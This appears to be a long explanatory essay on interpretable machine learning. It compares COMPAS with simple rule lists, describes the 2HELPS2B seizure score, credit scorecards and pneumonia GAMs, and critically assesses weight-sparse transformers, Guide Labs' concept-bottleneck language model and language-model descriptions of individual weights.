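In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS, the rearrest score that American courts use, with a linear classifier based only on a person's age and number of previous convictions. On the records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS was right about 65.4 per cent of the time and the two-feature model about 66.8 per cent. About 45 per cent of the defendants were arrested again within two years, so always predicting no arrest would have been right about 55 per cent of the time.

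The three-rule list that Rudin compares with COMPAS came from CORELS, a training method that searches for the rule list with the best balance of errors and length. Rudin reports that CORELS took less than a minute to find the list from the Broward County data and prove that no other list had a better balance. The list's rates of true and false positives were similar to those of COMPAS. A judge could memorise the list, and a defendant could check its result without help.

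The comparisons favour the small models in one respect, because Dressel and Farid trained them on cases from Broward County and tested them on other cases from the same county, while the designers of COMPAS built it for use across the country. COMPAS also gives a score from 1 to 10 rather than a yes or no, so the researchers had to choose a cut-off, and they counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of arrest. Even so, COMPAS did not beat a formula with two inputs on these data, as a product that courts pay for should be able to do.

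COMPAS may not be a large model. Dressel and Farid wrote that it used 137 features, which fits Rudin's count. Equivant, the company behind it, replied that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the 137 questions assess a defendant's needs, such as treatment. Rudin observes that, according to its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if it weren't proprietary. If Equivant is right, the comparison is between small published models and a small secret one, so it provides little evidence about the effect of size. With six inputs, an error rate of 1 per cent per entry would also affect only about 6 per cent of forms.

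Secrecy also made it harder to settle whether COMPAS scores depend on race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS was almost twice as likely to wrongly label black defendants high-risk as white ones. ProPublica also fitted a linear model to the scores and concluded that they depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects to the second conclusion because COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so a linear approximation could give race a weight that it doesn't have in the real formula. Outsiders can measure unequal error rates without seeing a model, but they need the model itself to learn which inputs it uses.

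Dressel and Farid's formula had a similar gap in error rates between black and white defendants, although it did not use race as an input. The formula is small enough that the likely source is easy to see, because its inputs, previous convictions and age, are both correlated with race in these data. A court could then debate whether to count old convictions, but a readable formula does not by itself close the gap.

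A visible formula would also help judges combine it with what they know about a case. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a formula based on age and convictions, they could see at once that it was missing. These comparisons don't show whether judges would then make better decisions, because they used past records and gave no judge a simple model to work with. In the apartment experiments, people who could see a two-feature formula were no better at correcting it than people who couldn't.

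### A seizure score for hospital patients

Hospital patients with brain injuries or other serious illnesses can have seizures without visible symptoms. Doctors detect these with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, but continuous monitoring is expensive and equipment is scarce. In 2017, Aaron Struck and colleagues published 2HELPS2B, a scoring system that estimates a patient's risk of seizures from a short initial recording. Its name is a mnemonic for the items it scores.

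| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A rhythmic or repeating pattern faster than two per second (2H) | 1 |
| Isolated epileptiform discharges, or abnormal spikes (E) | 1 |
| Certain patterns on one side of the brain, or independently on both (L) | 1 |
| Extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern (P) | 1 |
| A previous seizure (S) | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges (2B) | 2 |

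The total converts to a probability by the formula

risk of seizure = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − points))

A patient with isolated spikes and a previous seizure has 2 points, which gives a risk of about 27 per cent. With no points the risk is about 5 per cent, and with 6 it is about 95 per cent. Doctors can look these values up on a card, so they only have to add up the points.

An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the items and points in 2HELPS2B, using recordings from nearly 4,800 patients. Like SLIM, it searches directly for whole-number points. The older shortcut is to fit a logistic regression and round its coefficients, which Rudin says tends to produce less accurate scores. 2HELPS2B had an AUROC of about 0.82 in the original study.

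Struck and colleagues tested the score again in 2020 on the records of about 2,100 patients. They concluded that one hour of recording was enough for patients who scored zero, while those with one point needed about 12 hours and those with two or more needed at least 24. A hospital can therefore move its monitors to the patients most likely to need them. Because the study used existing records, it shows that the score predicts seizures but not that patients recover better when doctors use it.

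The neurologist can understand the whole formula, but the patient's family or a doctor without EEG training can follow only the addition. Most of the difficult work happens before scoring, when someone has to look at many channels of electrical activity and decide whether a given wave counts as epileptiform. Experts sometimes disagree about this. The score is small partly because specialists have already reduced the recording to a few meaningful findings, as Rudin's team did with repair tickets in New York.

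### Credit scores with about thirty characteristics

Many models in daily use are too large to memorise but small enough to print on a few sheets of paper. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac (now FICO), described one in his published comment on Breiman's 2001 paper. As Rudin recounts, all the models Hoadley fitted with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on the test data. Hoadley then tried to add interactions by making small adjustments for overlapping groups of customers, but nothing improved on the single scorecard that applied to everyone, which he called the Fat Scorecard.

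A colleague had earlier trained a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data, and the scorecard slightly outperformed it. Unlike most case reports, this one compares a readable model with a black box on the same task. However, it covers only one dataset and came from an employee of a company that sold scorecards. Breiman dismissed the result as an exception, while Rudin considers it the norm and cites similar results on newer FICO data. The accuracy benchmarks for credit support Rudin more than Breiman, though they don't show that every lender would get the same result.

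A scorecard of this kind is a GAM with stepped curves. If each of 36 characteristics has five bands, it contains 180 point values, which makes it a medium-sized model. An analyst can check whether the points for each characteristic rise and fall sensibly, and Rudin suggests that the scorecard may have beaten the network because it was easier to troubleshoot. But no loan officer could keep 180 values in mind. American law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons, and the official guidance says that giving more than four is unlikely to help, so applicants never see most of the values.

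Hoadley's finding also makes those reasons look somewhat arbitrary. If 27 characteristics do as well as 36, a lender could leave out nine without losing accuracy, and leaving out a different nine might give the same applicant different reasons for a refusal. Each explanation would be true of its own scorecard without necessarily identifying the one real cause of the applicant's high credit risk.

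### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a rule-learning method trained on the same data produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors recognised this as dangerously wrong and could explain it. Hospitals had usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

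The pattern was real, but using it to decide who should stay at home would have taken away the care that had produced it. The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but they chose logistic regression instead because the network might have learned other unknown patterns like it.

Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the data in 2015 with a GAM that also included some two-feature terms. It used 46 features of about 14,000 patients, and its AUROC was about 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma effect appeared as a term that lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower it, probably for similar reasons. Because the model is a sum, experts can correct one term without retraining the others. Leaving asthma out of the data before training may not work as well, because the model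 can recover the pattern from related features, such as wheezing.

A doctor who saw only the asthma term would have known that it was wrong, so decomposability was enough to find the problem, and nobody had to simulate this model. Caruana and his colleagues already knew about asthma when they trained the GAM, so the discovery in the 1990s is stronger evidence that readable models help people find errors they didn't know about. The chest pain and lung disease terms suggest that checking each term can reveal further mistakes, at least when the readers are researchers with medical help and enough time.

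The same 2015 paper describes a much larger GAM, with nearly 4,000 features, for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers proposed sorting the terms for each patient by how much they contributed, so that a doctor would see the most important ones first. But a misleading term that affected only a few patients could stay hidden unless someone happened to look at one of those patients or worked through thousands of charts.

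### Choices behind a short formula

A person who can recite a model's formula may still not know what its inputs mean. Rudin mentions the Burgess model, a 1928 scoring system that gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant" to predict whether they would violate parole. Adding up the points was easy, but the total depended on how an official decided who was a ne'er-do-well. The inputs to Rotterdam's model included similar judgements by caseworkers, and one of its language codes was 0. Many people had that code, and it went with higher risk scores, but the city admitted it didn't know what the code meant.

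The label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict, can be just as unclear. Rotterdam's fraud label covered many kinds of violation, including failure to report a change in living situation, so a high score didn't necessarily point to deliberate fraud. Recidivism models learn from arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. In the pneumonia data, the label recorded whether patients died after treatment, but doctors needed to know who would die without it. Lenders have a related problem, because they only learn whether someone repays if they grant the loan, so the applicants they refuse have no label.

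Errors in preparing the labels can also go unnoticed. In 2019, the economist Matias Barenstein showed that ProPublica had made a mistake in the Broward County dataset that Dressel and Farid used. ProPublica had meant to include only people it could follow for two years, but it kept people with a new arrest even if their follow-up was shorter. This raised the apparent rate of rearrest from about 36 to 45 per cent. A model that learns from these data will tend to overestimate everyone's risk, and someone reading a formula with two coefficients and a constant can't tell from it that the constant is too high.

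Finally, somebody has to decide which scores lead to action. The applicant in the loan example passed with 1 point, but would have failed under the same point values if the lender had set the pass mark at 2. Rotterdam referred the highest-scoring 10 per cent of people for investigation, so whether someone came under suspicion depended on other people's scores as well as their own. The monitoring times for 2HELPS2B are based on accepting a chance of up to 5 per cent that a patient's seizures go undetected. A hospital that accepted only 2 per cent would have to monitor many patients for longer, even though their scores would be the same. The right limit depends on how much harm a missed seizure does and on who else needs the monitor, which the points don't measure.

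## Neural networks built to be transparent at large scale

Language models write programs and answer questions in ordinary prose, which no scorecard or short rule list can do. They are transformers, a type of neural network that can have billions of parameters. Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that developers specify how such networks learn but not what they learn. Two recent projects tried to build transformers that people can interpret. Researchers at OpenAI removed most of the connections inside the network, so that each remaining part does less. The company Guide Labs kept most of the network unchanged but made its output pass through tens of thousands of named concepts.

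### Forcing most weights to zero

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called channels, which every layer reads and updates. Some layers consist of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the channels and adds its result back to them. The weights in these sums make up most of the network's parameters. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

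In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost none of the weights are zero. If there are 2,048 channels, each neuron reads from and writes to all of them. Many neurons also respond to a mixture of unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while keeping most weights at zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if later updates made it large enough. The number of weights kept fell over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which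 made the network less likely to spread a concept over many channels.

One component is dense. It is a table with an entry for every pair of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary, and each entry records how strongly one token predicts that the other comes next. The table has about 4.2 million parameters but is easy to understand because every parameter has the same kind of meaning. A GAM's parameter count can be just as misleading about how hard the model is to understand.

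### How a circuit is isolated and measured

A circuit is the small part of a neural network that carries out one behaviour. To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

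For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest part of the network that can still perform it. The program learns an on-off switch for every node, which can be a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one of the main channels. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training text. The program penalises wrong answers and every node left on. The target error corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86 per cent.

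Gao and colleagues measure the size of a circuit by its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. They average the sizes over the tasks with a geometric mean, which is less affected by one very large circuit than an ordinary average is. By this measure, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

When the researchers did the reverse and switched off only the circuit's nodes, performance on the task collapsed. The circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the task. But fixing a node at its average is a fairly mild way to remove it. A stricter test, which replaces the node's value with values it takes on other texts, was much harder to pass in early trials. Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits aren't fully faithful by that standard.

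### The circuit that closes a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model must close the string in `print("hello` with a double quotation mark and the string in `print('hello` with a single one. The circuit does this in two steps.

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
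2. In a later layer, attention finds the token that the first neuron marked and copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the text. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative value with a single one.

The copying depends on match scores, because attention gives each earlier token a weight proportional to e raised to its score. If the opening mark scores 5 and ten other tokens score 0, the mark's share of the weight is e^5 / (e^5 + 10), or about 148 / 158, which is 94 per cent. The copied value therefore comes almost entirely from that mark.

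A person can follow this circuit on paper, so it is simulatable, and each node has a meaning, so it is also decomposable. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers had already found neurons for quotes, brackets and negation in an older type of network in 2015 and 2016. The advance in the sparse model is a complete account of how such neurons connect to produce an answer.

That account covers only what the circuit's parts do in the task. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on the full training text and found that some had a single meaning but others did not.

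### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 200 give only 0.01. A reader can therefore predict that in a long enough nested list, the average will fall below the threshold and the model will mistakenly close only one bracket.

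Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the unpruned sparse model, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. They also caused the opposite error in the sparse model by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list. The researchers used the circuit to predict errors on inputs they hadn't studied, which is stronger evidence that they understood it than its small number of edges.

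The bracket circuit is more complicated than its description. In simplified form it has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the channels it uses have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The description also leaves out 59 other neurons and attention channels, with another 1,217 edges. The researchers simplified the circuit by removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate. They acknowledge that careless editing of this kind can hide complexity.

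Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher roughly a day. If a larger model had 10,000 behaviours of similar difficulty, describing them all would take one person about 40 years.

### Why larger sparse models can be easier to read

When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted code better and its circuits became smaller. A wider model has more neurons for the same number of connections, so each neuron can do less, and the connections can be arranged in more ways. This is a clear exception to the idea that models become harder to interpret as they grow, at least if size means the total number of parameters.

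At a fixed total size, adding nonzero weights improves prediction but enlarges the circuits, which makes the model harder to read. Gao and colleagues report that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters is still a challenge. Longer training didn't solve this, because it improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger.

Another obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The fastest circuits on modern chips multiply solid blocks of numbers and can't process scattered nonzero weights efficiently. On one common chip, the H100, these circuits do about 989 trillion operations a second, while everything else does about 60 trillion. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so they rule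 out using the method to build a readable version of the most capable models.

The researchers suggest studying smaller sparse models, perhaps up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to learn which circuits to look for in larger models. They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values. When they changed a channel in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, and both tests used a dense model with only four layers.

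### A language model with named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer that makes a neural network compute its output from named, human-readable concepts. For example, a lender's network could estimate how strongly an applicant's letter indicates "stable job" or "recent illness", and a short formula would turn those estimates into a decision.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a much larger version of this idea. The company's model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters. It fills in missing tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly one token at a time. Just before the final step, a concept module splits the network's internal state into three parts, so that the score for each possible token is an exact sum:

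score = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The known concepts come from a library of over 33,000 names that Guide Labs prepared before training. The discovered concepts are about 100,000 further directions that the model learned without preset names. The residual is whatever the first two parts leave out. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute to any score, so a reader has at most 160 concept terms to consider.

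In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model warns about risk and recommends diversifying. The known concepts that contributed most to part of the answer were "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Retail Speculative Trading". "Second-Person Address", which concerns style, ranked lower. A reader can see each term's contribution separately, as in a GAM. But a transformer computes the concept strengths, so the reader can't see how the inputs determine each term, which a GAM does show.

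The concept module holds only about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters. Guide Labs doesn't claim that people can understand the rest. It defines inherent interpretability as a guarantee about specific questions, such as which concepts contributed to an output, and says this doesn't make every neuron transparent.

### Where the names came from

Guide Labs built the concept library mostly with language models. One model assigned short tags to 44 million passages, producing about 14 million different tags. Guide Labs then grouped similar tags, removed incoherent groups and had a language model name the remaining groups. Finally, it trained a smaller model to label about 11 billion passages with the resulting concepts.

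The labels are often approximate. A language model rated how relevant the predicted labels were to passages outside the training set, and the average rating was 2.94 out of 5. Each label also applies to a whole passage, so most of the training data didn't show which words expressed the concept.

Guide Labs tested the names with a small human study. For each of 100 concepts, people saw only the words most strongly associated with it and tried to name what the words had in common. They judged the words to be a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses, borderline in 27 per cent and incoherent in 17 per cent. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from.

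| Source of the name | Average fit, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Concept library | 3.98 |
| Another person in the study | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The library's names fitted the words better than names people wrote, and much better than the wrong names. This is reasonable evidence that the names describe real topics, although the study tested only 34 concepts, about one in 1,000. But the study compared the names with words in the training text. Both came from the library rather than the model, so the study couldn't test whether Steerling-8B uses "Risk and Danger" to represent risk.

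### The scaling experiments and the cost in accuracy

To test whether the concept module becomes a greater disadvantage in larger models, Guide Labs trained two types of language model with and without it. Training the versions with the module took from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. All results in this part are the company's own measurements.

Guide Labs concludes that the module adds a small, fixed offset to the curve relating performance to computation. Taken literally, the fitted curves are even more favourable to the module. In the conventional type of model, ten times as much computation lowered the prediction error by about 13 per cent without concepts and 15 per cent with them. The company attributes the difference to its smallest models, which are handicapped because the concept library takes up most of their parameters. This is plausible, but it also means that the curves are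 unreliable for estimating how much the module reduces performance in large models.

Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these experiments. One of the company's fitted curves predicted an error of 2.61 for it, and a simpler curve predicted 2.25. The actual error was 2.72. The first curve was fairly accurate for a model with concepts, but it can't show how well the same model would have done without them.

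The comparison with other developers' models has a similar limitation. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven standard tests, while six open models of similar size averaged about 58 per cent, ranging from 48.2 to 67.3. Guide Labs points out that these models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. They also had different training data, so the gap of about 6 points reflects these differences as well as the accuracy lost by using the concepts. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Steerling-8B scored 46.4 per cent and Meta's LLaMA3 8B scored 65.4.

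A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence that transparency reduces performance. Guide Labs removed the residual from a model with about 1 billion parameters, so that every prediction had to go through the concepts. Performance fell enough that the company kept the residual in Steerling-8B. The concepts evidently didn't capture everything the model needed, even though there were more than 130,000 of them.

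### What the interpretability metrics measure

Guide Labs reports that four measures of interpretability improved as computation increased in both types of model, and concludes that its models become easier to understand as they grow. The table gives the final values for Steerling-8B.

| Metric | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | Errors in detecting which known concepts a passage contains |
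| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.55 | Linear overlap between known and discovered concepts |
| Concept contribution | 0.876 | Share of the scores that doesn't come from the residual |
| Known concept alignment | 3.77 out of 5 | Match between a concept's name and the tokens it promotes |

Concept contribution is easy to misread. For each token, it is calculated from the absolute sizes of the three parts:

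concept contribution = (|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

Suppose the known concepts contribute 1 point to a token's score, the discovered concepts 6 and the residual 1. The two kinds of concept together then supply 7/8 of the score, or 0.875, almost the same as Steerling-8B's average of 0.876, but only 1/8 comes from concepts with preset names. Their combined share would be the same if the known concepts contributed 6 points and the discovered ones 1. The average therefore doesn't measure how much of the output a reader could explain with the library.

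The other metrics have weaknesses too. Almost all of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any one passage, so a model can get a fairly low concept loss by giving every concept a very low probability. The independence loss detects only linear overlap, so it can miss close relationships, such as that between a quantity and its square when the quantity's values are spread symmetrically around zero.

For known concept alignment, a language model compares a concept's name with the tokens that the concept makes more likely. This comes closest of the four to testing what the names mean inside Steerling-8B, and an average of 3.77 suggests that most names are at least roughly right. But the score is little evidence of when the model activates a concept.

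None of these metrics covers the transformer that computes the concept strengths, and the transformer's share of the parameters grows with scale. The concept module accounts for about 89 per cent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, compared with 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. The metrics can therefore improve while the part that nobody can read gets larger. The results support only the claim that the final layer of concepts works better in larger models.

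The measures didn't improve steadily during training either. In the last third of Steerling-8B's main training run, the independence loss rose sharply, meaning the known and discovered concepts overlapped more. Guide Labs blamed its training schedule and partly corrected the problem in a later stage.

### Hidden information and misleading names

Concept leakage occurs when a concept's strength also encodes information unrelated to the concept's name. Suppose the lender's network should give "stable job" a strength of 0.90 whenever an applicant has one. If people from wealthy postcodes repay more often, training might raise the strength to 0.95 for them and lower it to 0.85 for others. Two applicants with equally secure jobs would then get different scores, and the difference would appear in the explanation as a difference in job stability.

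The arithmetic of such an explanation is still correct, because changing the "stable job" value changes the score by exactly the stated amount. An exact sum therefore can't rule out leakage. Guide Labs makes this distinction itself, using the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender.

The company's main defence against leakage is to replace the model's estimated concepts with the correct labels during part of training. The labels carry no extra information, so the final layer can't learn to depend on any. The program always made this replacement at first, but only half the time by the end of the main run. Penalties also keep the estimates close to the labels and discourage overlap with the discovered concepts. The discovered concepts and the residual may also reduce leakage, since they can carry information that the labels don't cover.

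These measures probably help, but the replacement rate fell from a half to zero in the last stage of training so that the model would learn to work with its own estimates. Guide Labs explains that relying on estimates allows leakage to develop. None of the four metrics measures leakage directly. A more direct test would check whether, in passages about sport, the strength of the "sports" concept predicts the gender of the people in them.

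A concept's name can also fail to match its use if activating the concept doesn't produce the expected text. Guide Labs tested this by steering, which means adding a concept's direction to the network's internal state. After the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, didn't respond at any steering strength. The company then trained the model specifically to respond to steering, and the average score for how strongly the intended concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2.

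Steering lets people act on a concept, but it wasn't clearly better than describing the concept in the prompt. On a combined score for concept and fluency, the final model got 1.15 with steering, while the earlier version got 1.16 when Guide Labs used a prompt instead.

### Thousands of readable parts

Even if every name were accurate, nobody could take in the whole library. Reading the known concepts at ten seconds each would take about 94 hours, and the reader would still not know which concepts tend to occur together or how the model uses the discovered concepts. A single answer is more manageable, but each of its tokens can have up to 160 concept terms. A list of the top five may leave out many small contributions that together decide the outcome, as could happen in the lender's linear model with 100 minor features.

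Guide Labs replies that its guarantee covers particular questions, not the whole model. That is a fair response for someone who wants to know why a certain answer mentioned risk or to suppress a concept, but it is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know what the model might do in untested situations.

Sparse transformers have the same problem at the level of individual circuits. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, even on optimistic assumptions. They say that people might need software to understand these circuits, and that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

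### Language models as readers

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a language model can describe what single weights are for. They used one of the sparse models published by Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text.

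The researchers set each weight in a sample to zero in turn and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. For each weight, they gave those places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of when the weight matters. Each description was also a short program, so the researchers could run it on any text. One weight in the story model, for example, mattered around words such as "called" and "shouted".

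To score a description, the researchers removed the weight everywhere, then restored it either only where the description applied or only elsewhere. Suppose removing the weight raises the model's error by 100 units, restoring it where the description applies recovers 85 of them, and restoring it elsewhere recovers 10. The weight then matters mainly where the description applies, and the score is the smaller of 0.85 and 1 − 0.10, which is 0.85. A description passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the tokens.

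The researchers then checked the descriptions on new text. The strictest test used ten new samples and required a reliably high average. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
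| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. About six times as many weights passed the strictest test in the sparse model as in the other. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter passed in the sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count every zero weight as trivially interpretable. But by that measure, a network with 99 per cent zeros would score 99 per cent even if nobody could explain any of its nonzero weights.

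Even in the sparse models, at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no adequate description on the strictest test. Some may have too little effect to measure, while others may do several jobs or have a simple description that the language model missed. This result doesn't necessarily mean that circuits are unreadable, because the test required one description to work across all kinds of text, whereas Gao and colleagues explained their circuits one task at a time.

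The language model in this study guessed what examples of text had in common without reading the network's structure, much as people in the feed-ranking experiment tried to work out an algorithm from familiar concepts. Its descriptions cover when a weight matters, but not how it combines with others. Correct descriptions of all nine edges in the quotation-mark circuit might each mention quotation marks without showing that one neuron detects the mark and another records its type. A harder test would be to give a language model a whole circuit and have it predict failures, such as the one on long lists.

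Someone who relies on a language model's summary of a large transparent model is trusting a black box to explain it. The summary is then similar to a post-hoc explanation, with the advantage that people can check it against the transparent model's own parts. The results for Pythia-70m show why this check is needed. A language model wrote descriptions of Pythia-70m's weights, and 12 per cent of the weights had descriptions that passed when tested on the text used to write them, but almost none did on ten new samples.
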